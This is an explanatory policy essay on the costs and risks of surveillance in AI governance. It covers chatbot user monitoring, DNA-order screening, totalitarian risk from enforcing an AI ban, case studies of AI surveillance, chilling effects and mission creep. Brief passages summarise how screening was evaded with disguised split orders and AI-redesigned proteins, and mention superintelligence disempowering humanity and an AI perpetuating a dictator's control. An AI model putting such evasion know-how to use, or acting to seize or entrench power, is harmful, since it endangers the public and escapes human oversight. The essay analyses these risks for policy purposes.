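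A case in Canada shows that a company can detect a dangerous user and still fail to prevent an attack. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia over conversations about violence, and reviewers banned it. According to the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and some wanted to. The company decided that the conversations did not show credible or imminent planning. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school. OpenAI later found that the user had opened a second account after the ban.

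In a letter to the Canadian government that month, OpenAI wrote that it had made its criteria more flexible because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. As with al-Mihdhar, somebody already had the warning, and collecting more data would have helped only if they had acted on it.

A lower threshold will also send police to more people who intend no harm. Suppose that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and ten of the users later attack someone. Reporting every account would give the police 9,990 needless cases. That might be worth it to catch ten attackers, and any screening of the whole population would produce far more cases. But the police would end up investigating novelists, troubled teenagers and people with a dark sense of humour.

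Google's scanning for child abuse images shows how a wrong report can harm someone. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images, a reviewer agreed, and the company reported him. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022 that the police had investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, which held his emails, contacts and family photographs. The case involved photo storage rather than a chatbot, and the software correctly recognised what was in the pictures but could not determine why he had taken them.

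Monitoring by developers also has a large gap. A company can watch conversations on its own servers, but it can't see what someone does with a model they have downloaded and run privately. Determined attackers have the most reason to run models this way, so companies will see more of the careless and impulsive ones.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who has learned from a chatbot how to make a pathogen still needs the material. Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which voluntarily compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If an order matches part of a dangerous virus or toxin, staff ask what it is for before shipping anything.

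Nearly all the matches are innocent, since vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and flag 1 percent. Only one flag in 10,000 would be correct, a hundred times worse than in the example of the 300 million people. Yet about six employees could spend an hour on each flagged order. Each order already comes with a name and address, and nobody has to judge from a conversation whether the customer is likely to become violent. A legitimate laboratory can usually explain its work, and the company can hold the delivery until it has an answer.

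The method works less well against people who try to evade it. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. The fragments were harmless on their own, but a skilled group might join such pieces. A supplier that sees only part of an order has the same difficulty as a cloud company that rents out a few of the chips in a larger training run.

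AI has created another way around the screening. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, without making any of them. Screening programs missed many of these versions because their sequences were no longer similar enough to the originals. The researchers helped the developers improve the programs, which then caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work. This is a considerable improvement, but an attacker who can generate thousands of designs may find one that works among the remaining 3 percent.

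Incomplete coverage is a simpler problem. Some suppliers do not screen, and a laboratory with a benchtop synthesis machine can make short pieces of DNA without ordering them. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind private buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A rule binding on every supplier and machine maker would close more of the gap than better software at companies that already screen.

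## Would surveillance of AI development make totalitarian rule more likely?

A worldwide limit on AI development needs an enforcer strong enough to impose it on every laboratory and data centre. Some opponents fear the enforcer more than they fear AI, because the enforcer could become a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Supporters reply that such a dictatorship is more likely if AI development continues unchecked.

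### What stable totalitarianism means

*Stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes totalitarian rule as the complete, enforced subservience of a whole population to the state. A stable totalitarian regime is one that can keep this control indefinitely. The profile calls this a fate as bad as extinction or worse, since millions or billions of people would live under oppression with very little hope of escape.

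The economist Bryan Caplan wrote an early account, *The Totalitarian Threat*, for a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argues that these governments needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants.

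Terror on the scale seen under Hitler, Stalin and Mao did not last long. In extracts posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler ruled for less than thirteen years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao. He asks whether totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature or the world was lucky. If it was luck, a future regime could learn from these failures and last much longer.

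80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past regimes to foreign rivals, resistance at home, and changes of leadership or values over time. Surveillance mainly helps a regime against resistance at home, because people can hardly organise a revolt if the police hear about it first.

Rival states threaten a totalitarian regime even when they do not invade. Caplan argues that a regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. Officials who see how people live in freer countries may stop believing, so a careful dictator would cut them off from foreign influence. But a country that does this will fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this dilemma. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that nobody could leave a world government, so people harmed by its policies could not "vote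 with their feet". Caplan concludes that the greatest political danger is any movement towards world government, and the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

AI might help a totalitarian regime outlast its dictator. 80,000 Hours imagines a dictator who leaves an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network, with instructions to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Error-correcting software would keep those goals from drifting. This is speculation. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an online discussion, one participant asked for any plausible account of a global regime that lasted more than a hundred generations. Others suggested that such a regime might genetically engineer people to be docile or use mind-reading technology to stop revolts.

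Caplan, quoted on Econlib (2008), estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1 percent. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's figure comes to about 0.5 percent per century, so the two estimates are compatible. Neither rests on much evidence, and Caplan says he has never lost sleep over the possibility.

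### From a ban on AI to a police state

Caplan warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the justification for a world government that then turned totalitarian. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, made a detailed version of this argument about AI. (He is not the Peter Barnett who studied how much compute new ideas need.) The argument has three premises:

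1. A lasting limit on AI needs enforcement in every country.
2. Worldwide enforcement needs a central authority with great powers of surveillance and coercion.
3. Somebody could seize those powers, or they could become permanent.

If all three are true, a lasting limit makes totalitarian rule more likely. To show that the limit would be a mistake, a critic also has to show that it would add more risk than it removed.

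Matthew Barnett thinks that a long pause in AI development would probably require a world government, and that creating one might mean going to war with countries that refused to join. He compares AI with tax havens. Governments broadly agree that tax havens hurt them and have repeatedly tried to get rid of them, but individual countries still profit from offering low rates. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more, and Barnett suggests that it could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

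He expects that human-level AI will eventually be trainable with about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, continued progress would bring the price back down in seven to ten years. Better training methods would reduce the cost further. Researchers can develop many of these methods in small experiments, so he thinks stopping their development would take a central power strong enough to run a worldwide monitoring system and a police force that suppressed what people normally consider free speech.

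The hardware part of this argument assumes that chips keep improving during the ban. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid research into better AI chips, which could slow the fall in prices considerably. But enforcing that restriction would mean monitoring chip designers as well as AI researchers, which would add to the critics' concerns.

Somebody could seize the powers used to control AI, or never give them up. Temporary restrictions can last much longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Matthew Barnett expects the same with AI, partly because he doubts anyone could prove a new system safe within six months, or perhaps even decades. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years without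 a fixed end date.

The draft treaty has no fixed end date either, and would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that this might require years of demonstrated success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and perhaps solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Such a ban could become permanent without anyone having bad intentions, because sensible officials could find a good reason each year to keep it for another year.

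An authoritarian party could also win power and inherit a surveillance agency that an elected government had set up for a better purpose. 80,000 Hours cites the V-Dem research institute, which classifies about half of the world's countries as autocracies and finds the world slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago. China, one of the two countries that would lead the draft treaty, is already a one-party state.

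The effects could outlast the ban. Matthew Barnett points out that voters in eastern Germany still support socialist politicians more than voters in western Germany do, decades after reunification. This example shows that a political system can influence people's politics long after it ends, but not that totalitarian culture persists, since voting for a socialist party is not a sign of that culture.

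He thinks that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, but admits that this is uncertain and that advocates of a pause may not want such a state. He would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. In 2023 he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Evidence from newer models could change that judgement.

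Some opponents of a pause also argue that governments probably could not establish a worldwide ban, and that if they did, the risk of permanent tyranny would make the world worse off. These claims are consistent, but they apply to different bans, because a ban that countries can easily evade gives its enforcer little power. Whether any ban could be strong enough to work without being strong enough to support a dictatorship depends heavily on how long it has to last.

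### Would unrestrained AI concentrate power even more?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their treaty, including centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they dispute that this would make the treaty worse than having none. Without it, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government agencies, and with very little public oversight. If its makers could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and few institutions could stop them from making their rule permanent. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban would give society time to establish better ways to govern the technology.

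80,000 Hours says that most plausible routes to stable totalitarianism, and possibly all of them, involve advanced AI. To maintain such a regime, a ruler needs to defeat foreign rivals, suppress resistance and solve the succession problem, and a very capable AI system might help with each. If a ban kept such systems from everyone, future dictators couldn't use them either.

But the reply depends on someone being able to control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that is unlikely with methods like today's, and expect a superintelligence to disempower or kill everyone, including its makers. Their argument about dictatorship is therefore mostly for readers who are more optimistic about control. Those readers might also expect several companies to reach superintelligence at about the same time, so that none could dominate the others.

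A ban would also postpone the problem of concentrated power without removing it. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored AI development project. Whoever directed that project could gain the same power that the researchers fear a company would gain. Their plan would be safer only if governments used the time to put effective limits on the people in charge.

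### Are AI chips like uranium?

States already accept intrusive controls on nuclear technology without a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in most countries. Its inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras, but they cannot arrest anyone. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections, export controls and limits on publishing nuclear research as precedents for their treaty. If these precedents apply to AI, worldwide enforcement does not require a central authority with police powers.

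The chip supply chain strengthens this reply, because a few countries can use ordinary export controls to withhold new AI chips from a state that refuses to cooperate. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would also remain separate powers, each running its own checks on the other, so the rivalry that Caplan considers so important would survive. However, the two countries could use the treaty to keep everyone else weak, since they would be the only initial members of its governing council.

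Critics of the comparison between AI chips and uranium argue that people use the two differently. Uranium has two main uses, making electricity and making bombs. Inspectors can monitor a reactor without learning what anybody does with the electricity, because households and factories never handle the uranium. Hospitals, banks and newspapers use AI chips directly, so an overseer who checks what the chips are doing comes much closer to checking what those organisations are doing. According to these critics, no known technique can identify only the dangerous uses and leave all the others private.

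The critics' claim is too strong as a general one. Billing records can clear a hospital of suspicion without revealing what it computes, and RAND's *fixed set* would obstruct large training runs without examining anybody's data. But the critics are largely right about computing jobs large enough to be suspicious, because researchers have tested most privacy-preserving ways of checking them only on a small scale.

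The nuclear system may also do little harm to liberty because it is weak. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and the world has survived so far. Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so they cannot accept even one such failure. Their treaty would let members disrupt a rogue project by other means if sanctions did not stop it. The nuclear precedent is therefore less reassuring, because a system that must never fail needs stronger powers than the International Atomic Energy Agency has.

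### What hold would monitoring data centres give over citizens?

Another reply is that even a government that abuses its powers could not do much to its population with the information that an AI treaty requires. Knowing that a building in Malaysia contains 10,000 chips does not help the police find out who attended a demonstration. Scher and colleagues would leave small clusters and home computers unmonitored. A government that wanted to control its citizens would be far more interested in their telephones, faces and bank accounts, and it could monitor those without an AI treaty.

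The reply is convincing for a register of chips. It becomes less so as the overseer collects more.

| What the overseer collects or controls | What a repressive government could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Chip registers and power readings | See which companies, universities and foreign states have a lot of computing power |
| Cloud providers' customer records | Identify and put pressure on organisations that rent chips |
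| The contents of workloads | Read private data and unpublished work |
| Lists of researchers and records of interviews | Intimidate tens of thousands of people with rare skills |
| Licences that chips need in order to run | Shut down a newspaper, a bank or a region that depends on AI |

The last row shows that a government can gain power over people without collecting information about them. The more an economy depends on AI, the more its people would have to fear from whoever could switch off its chips. If Matthew Barnett is right that AI will make countries immensely rich, this threat would be greater, because they would have more to lose if they were cut off from AI.

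Monitoring data centres could also give an authority power over its rivals. 80,000 Hours says that a state that dominated the world could use surveillance to track the technological progress of anyone who might threaten it. An AI treaty would collect some of the same information. If the authority secretly exempted itself from the ban, it would be the only one with advanced AI and would know how far behind everyone else was. This is one reason both leading powers would need to be able to inspect each other.

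The distinction between monitoring data centres and monitoring citizens would become less useful as better training methods made it possible to train dangerous models on small clusters and eventually on home computers. Overseers would then have to abandon the limit, restrict research or monitor small machines.

### What AI surveillance has done so far

Existing systems give some evidence of how governments use AI surveillance once they have it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in six countries, using public documents, audits, procurement notices and investigative journalism to find out how officials justified, built, tested and supervised each one.

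| System | Country | Official purpose | What the study reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sfera | Russia | Paying metro fares by facial recognition | Police had detained 141 identified Moscow residents over protests by 2022 |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China (Xinjiang) | Public security | It combines medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority |
| Lavender | Israel (Gaza) | Identifying militants | It had a 10 percent error margin, and analysts reportedly checked targets for only 20 seconds |
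| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Police operators have wide freedom to decide what use is proportionate |
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Fighting crime | Users often record vague reasons for their searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | Tests wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and Amsterdam dismantled it after audits |

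The Moscow system is a clear case of *mission creep*, the use of a surveillance power for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Officials introduced it as a convenient way to pay for the metro. Residents who had protested against the government later reported that police arrested them preemptively before major holidays. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data did not protect them, because its restrictions do not apply to intelligence, national security or law enforcement.

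Sania and colleagues found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, such as safeguards that users ignored and the merging of databases. They had expected the features to differ greatly. But the outcomes varied. Amsterdam published the results of its pilot and abandoned the system, while Russia, China, and the users of the American cameras and British vans are still expanding theirs.

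The study also suggests that dividing a surveillance system among many organisations does not make it safe. In a centralised system, few people can refuse an order from the top, but in the American camera network, which a private company runs for police forces, businesses and neighbourhoods, it is hard to say who is responsible for abuse. Informal data-sharing also let federal agencies get around state laws restricting access to number-plate records. The same could happen with the customer records that AI rules require cloud companies to keep.

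Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English. They looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain such practices for later research. Six cases selected this way cannot show how often AI surveillance leads to repression, or whether it keeps governments in power longer, the question that matters most for stable totalitarianism.

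The findings apply only partly to surveillance of AI development, because all six systems collect information about people. The Moscow police could use a payment system against protesters because it already recognised their faces. A chip register contains nothing they could use in that way. Monitoring researchers would be much more similar to the six systems, because it would give officials a list of people, records of their work and interviews, and a reason to treat some of them as dangerous before they had broken any law.

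The Xinjiang system also shows that governments can already carry out mass repression with existing technology. It collects information with advanced image recognition, but uses simple rules to select people for police detention. This weakens the claim that banning advanced AI would disarm dictators. A ban on more capable AI might prevent a repressive regime from becoming permanent, but it would do little for people already living under one.

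### How large would the added risk have to be?

Suppose that a ban lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *a* and raises the chance of stable totalitarianism by *b*. If stable totalitarianism is *w* times as bad as the AI catastrophe, the ban is worthwhile on these two counts when

a > w × b

Here *b* is the risk that enforcement adds minus the risk that the ban removes by keeping advanced AI away from would-be dictators. Scher and colleagues in effect claim that *b* is negative. If they are right, the ban would reduce both dangers. Matthew Barnett thinks that *b* is positive for a long ban and that the evidence for a large *a* is weak.

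The table shows how large *b* would have to be to cancel the benefit of a ban that halved the risk of an AI catastrophe.

| Risk of AI catastrophe without a ban | Reduction from the ban | Added risk that cancels it if both outcomes are equally bad | Added risk that cancels it if totalitarianism is twice as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
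| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 0.05 points | 0.025 points |

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify their treaty. If extinction and stable totalitarianism were equally bad, enforcement would then have to raise the risk of totalitarianism from under 1 percent to around 6 percent to cancel the treaty's benefit. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were only 1 percent, an increase in the totalitarian risk from 0.5 to 1 percent would cancel it. People may therefore disagree about the police-state objection mainly because they estimate the risk from AI differently, even if they agree about governments. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI that a ban would delay, which, according to Matthew Barnett, include much greater wealth and cures for ageing and disease.

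The added risk depends on the kind of pause. A developer that is several months ahead can use that lead for safety tests without any enforcement system. Its pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent, but it may be too short to solve much.

A national moratorium needs more enforcement, and a government might exempt its own military. AI development would then continue with less public oversight, in the part of the state best able to stage a coup. An international ban with good inspections could prevent this by covering military projects too. But tight worldwide enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue, so the ban would be more likely to become permanent. The enforcement system could also become oppressive. If enforcement were loose, development could continue in secret programmes or in the states least willing to cooperate.

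A short-term agreement between the leading countries would avoid some of these problems. The United States and China could suspend large training runs for a few months while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Checking that machines are idle is much easier than checking that they are doing only permitted work, and it would not require either government to monitor its citizens.

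## What does surveillance do to science and to ordinary life?

Surveillance can do harm even if no dictator takes control of it. People may stop reading or saying lawful things, colleagues may trust each other less, and a government may treat a whole group of scientists as suspects. Whether monitoring AI development would have these effects depends largely on whether the overseer watches data centres or people.

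### Do people avoid lawful things when someone is watching?

A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up lawful activity because they are being watched or fear that they are. It is hard to measure because nobody records what people decided not to do. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Hong Kong's national security law, notes that scholars have written a great deal about chilling effects but have published very little large-scale evidence from online political debate. Researchers usually compare behaviour before and after an event that suddenly made people more aware of surveillance.

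Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared views of Wikipedia articles before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures of June 2013. He took a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media for terrorism and found 48 matching articles in the English Wikipedia, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

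Average monthly views were 19 percent lower after the disclosures, but an average cannot separate a sudden drop from a longer decline. Penney therefore fitted the equation

views = a + b × t + c × D + d × s

where t is the number of months since the start of the data, D is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and s is the number of months since the disclosures. The number a is the starting level and b is the monthly growth before June 2013. A chilling effect should make c, the immediate jump, negative. An effect that deepens over time should also make d, the change in monthly growth, negative.

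With all 48 articles, views fell at once by over 30 percent and then kept growing as before. But fighting in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in two of the months. Without that article, the immediate drop was 24 percent, and views that had been growing by about 41,000 a month began to shrink by 26,000 a month. The evidence for a growing effect therefore depends on leaving out one article. Penney also looked at articles that should not worry anybody:

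| Articles | Immediate change in views | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | −24% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

Since the whole encyclopedia lost about 15 percent of its views that month, surveillance might explain roughly 10 of the 24 points. That is far less than the drop Keller reported in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, which said traffic to the articles had "plummeted almost 30 percent". The comparison with the security agencies is less stable. The gap between them and the most sensitive articles is 7 points in the table, but it grew to 18 points when Penney corrected for the fact that each month's views tend to resemble the previous month's.

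The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised the study's care but pointed out that it counted only desktop views of the terrorism articles, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney's totals for the whole encyclopedia covered all platforms, so phones may explain part of the contrast between falling views of those articles and rising views of Wikipedia overall. But a gradual move to phones cannot easily explain a sharp fall in a single month. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 might help to explain that fall, because it probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures.

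Other research suggests a smaller or shorter effect. Penney cites a study by Marthews and Tucker in which Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5 percent after the disclosures. He also cites Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, and found that people changed their behaviour at once but that the change "faded quickly". Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of his topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly on the unlikely side. The evidence supports a real but modest effect, and it is uncertain how long the effect lasts.

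Penney doubts that fear of prosecution explains his results, because nobody was going to prison for reading Wikipedia. He thinks people were more worried that the authorities might label them as deviant or criminal. The effect is probably larger where the state does punish people. *Self-Censorship Under Law* describes how Turkey arrested thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt, many for what they had written online, and cites researchers who measured a change in how Turkish users tweeted afterwards.

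A register of chips or a power meter would give people little reason to avoid a topic, because neither records what anyone reads or asks. Chilling effects become more likely when an overseer can see what cloud customers run or what people say to a chatbot. They would probably be strongest under a ban on certain research. Penney describes an older theory by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer that people avoid lawful acts when a law is vague and the penalty is serious. For example, a doctoral student who has found a faster way to train a medical model might not know whether it counts as a forbidden improvement to general training methods. It would be safer for the student to work on something else, and inspectors would not know what research had been lost.

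### What informers did to trust in East Germany

In the 1980s about one percent of East Germans were unofficial informers for the secret police, the Stasi. These ordinary citizens kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) investigates whether places that had had more informers still differed from those with fewer after Germany reunified in 1990.

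A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or discontented. The researchers instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Such counties could be alike in most ways, because the central government decided nearly all policy, but have very different numbers of informers, because each Stasi district office was responsible for its own territory and some relied on informers far more than others. The researchers also predicted each county's number of informers from the other counties in its district, and used that prediction in place of the actual number so that the county's own troubles could not produce the result.

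They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the density of informers, which is more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation. That is enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th. The same increase lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time that people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in counties with more informers were also less likely to work for themselves and took less interest in politics. The loss of trust came before the economic losses, and lower educational attainment seems to have been a main link between the two. In an earlier version from 2015, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch also found fewer patents per person where there had been more informers.

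The method assumes that nothing else important changed at the district borders. Officials had drawn those borders partly to spread economic activity evenly, though historians say they rarely succeeded. The effects grew when the researchers tightened the comparison, which makes the Stasi's choice of where to recruit a less likely explanation. Lichter and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021, with the same main result on trust.

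The findings are harder to apply to other countries. The study compares places with more and fewer informers inside one dictatorship, whose border guards had orders to shoot people who tried to leave. It cannot show what the same number of informers would do in a democracy with independent courts.

The Stasi study is also about betrayal by acquaintances, which cameras and power meters in a data centre would not involve. Monitoring AI researchers might involve it, because recruiting informants inside laboratories to find covert projects would resemble what the Stasi did. Whistleblowers report a specific crime under legal protection, unlike the Stasi's informers, who reported on everyday life. Large rewards for whistleblowers could still make colleagues wary of each other. Researchers often make progress by discussing half-formed ideas over lunch, and they might do this less if a careless remark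 could start an investigation.

### When a government suspects a group of scientists

In November 2018 the American attorney general, Jeff Sessions, launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against the theft of trade secrets and technology for China. One of its stated goals was to pursue "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China might persuade to pass on technology.

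Some of the cases were serious. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, received a 20-year sentence for trying to steal jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. But many of the academics the department charged were accused of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding on official forms, and several of these cases collapsed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to reach a verdict.

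The Justice Department never officially defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so journalists compiled their own record. Guo, Aloe and Hao found 77 cases for MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021). Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the law against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Of the 148 people charged, 88 percent were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. The conviction rate understates the programme's success, since many cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. People of Chinese heritage bore most of the risk of a mistaken charge, but their high share of defendants does not prove bias, because a programme about China would be likely to investigate people with ties there.

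The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said that he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but that its label had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Xie and colleagues' *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter before the programme ended. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid of conducting research, and 61 percent had considered leaving the United States. Frightened or angry people may have been more likely to respond, and hostility towards Asians during the pandemic probably contributed to the answers.

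*Reverse Brain Drain?* (2024), from a Stanford University research centre, found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 percent after the programme began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. But departures had already been rising for years as Chinese universities grew richer, so the programme cannot have caused all of the increase.

The best evidence on AI researchers is more reassuring. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions. High salaries and access to computing power may have kept them there despite the suspicion. The study also covered only established researchers, not students who decided not to come.

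Both governments have since put pressure on AI researchers more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports. In May 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. But since June 2025 the State Department has required foreign students to make their social media profiles public so that officials can read them, and that December it extended the rule to applicants for skilled-worker visas. Foreign AI researchers who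 want to work in the United States therefore have a new reason to be careful about what they post.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) predicts more of this. It argues that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, which gives governments a reason to impose publication blackouts and travel restrictions on civilian researchers. Officials who are unsure how much a discovery matters for national security may restrict it just in case. This is a forecast, but the travel advice in China fits it well.

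Monitoring only data centres would not require a list of researchers, so it would not directly produce this kind of suspicion. But it could produce a weaker version through customer checks like those in the American remote-access rule. A cautious manager might turn away a start-up because its founder has a Chinese name, reasoning that losing one small customer is better than breaking the rule.

### How a power acquires new uses

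The Moscow metro's payment system helped an authoritarian government arrest protesters, but mission creep also happens in democracies, often legally. A well-documented example is the "sneak and peek" search, in which American agents search a home or office and tell the owner only later. Some courts had allowed these searches before 2001. Congress authorized them nationwide in the Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and officials defended the searches as a way to investigate terrorists without alerting them.

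The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compiled the later numbers from official court reports in *Peekaboo, I See You* (2014). Agents used the power 47 times between September 2001 and April 2003. In the 2010 fiscal year they made 3,970 requests, of which 37 concerned terrorism. In 2013 they made 11,129 requests, of which 51 (about half of one percent) concerned terrorism and 9,401 concerned drugs.

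A defender could correctly reply that Congress never limited the power to terrorism and that a judge approves each search. The politicians who argued for the law talked about terrorism, but the change happened because the text also covered other crimes and police had far more drug cases than terrorism cases.

The same thing could happen to a system that watched only data centres. A chip register would interest tax inspectors, competition regulators and spies who wanted to know a foreign company's plans. Export controls on AI chips have arguably changed purpose already. The American government justified them on national security grounds but later agreed to relax them for Nvidia in return for a share of the revenue.

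These uses would mostly affect companies, but records of what customers compute could affect anybody. If inspectors could read the jobs on rented chips to find forbidden training runs, police would soon ask to search the same records for illegal images, and film studios for pirated films. Some of these requests would be reasonable, but together they would turn a system for finding a few dangerous projects into a general way to search private data.

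### Who bears the cost?

Many of the costs of complying with a rule do not depend on a company's size. Suppose that reports, audits and legal advice cost a chip owner $200,000 a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of the price of 10,000 H100s, which is about $310 million, but 40 percent of the price of 16.

Exempting small clusters, as Sastry and colleagues recommend, would spare their owners from surveillance. But they also report a worry that a threshold that is high today could eventually cover a sizeable part of the AI industry, because developers use more computing power every year. Lowering the threshold as training methods improve would also cover universities and start-ups.

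A threshold can also affect some sciences more than others. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report most models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a weapon. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has been very useful to medical research, took fewer than 10²³ operations. A lot of valuable science happens at this scale, where strict rules would be a nuisance.

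The burdens fall on different groups when a government restricts people and research instead of hardware:

| Group | Rules on large clusters | Rules on people and research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest AI companies | Most of the direct cost, which they can afford | Monitoring of their staff, with lawyers to help |
| Start-ups | Little below the threshold, though cloud providers may charge more | Delays in hiring and in releasing products |
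| Universities | Little, unless they share a large cluster | Review before publication, fewer foreign students |
| Open-source developers | Fewer large models to build on | Possible punishment for publishing code |
| Poorer countries | Licences and dependence on foreign clouds | Less access to published methods, visas and conferences |

Open-source developers have the most to lose from restrictions on research, because they work by publishing their code. A volunteer who improves training software has no employer to submit it for review, and a project's contributors may live in a dozen countries with different rules.

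Hardware rules might benefit large companies by burdening their smaller rivals more. Sastry and colleagues warn of *regulatory capture*, in which powerful companies use the state's authority for their own ends. They also point out that people have done most computing without needing anyone's permission, and that this freedom is a large part of why digital technology has contributed so much to economic growth.

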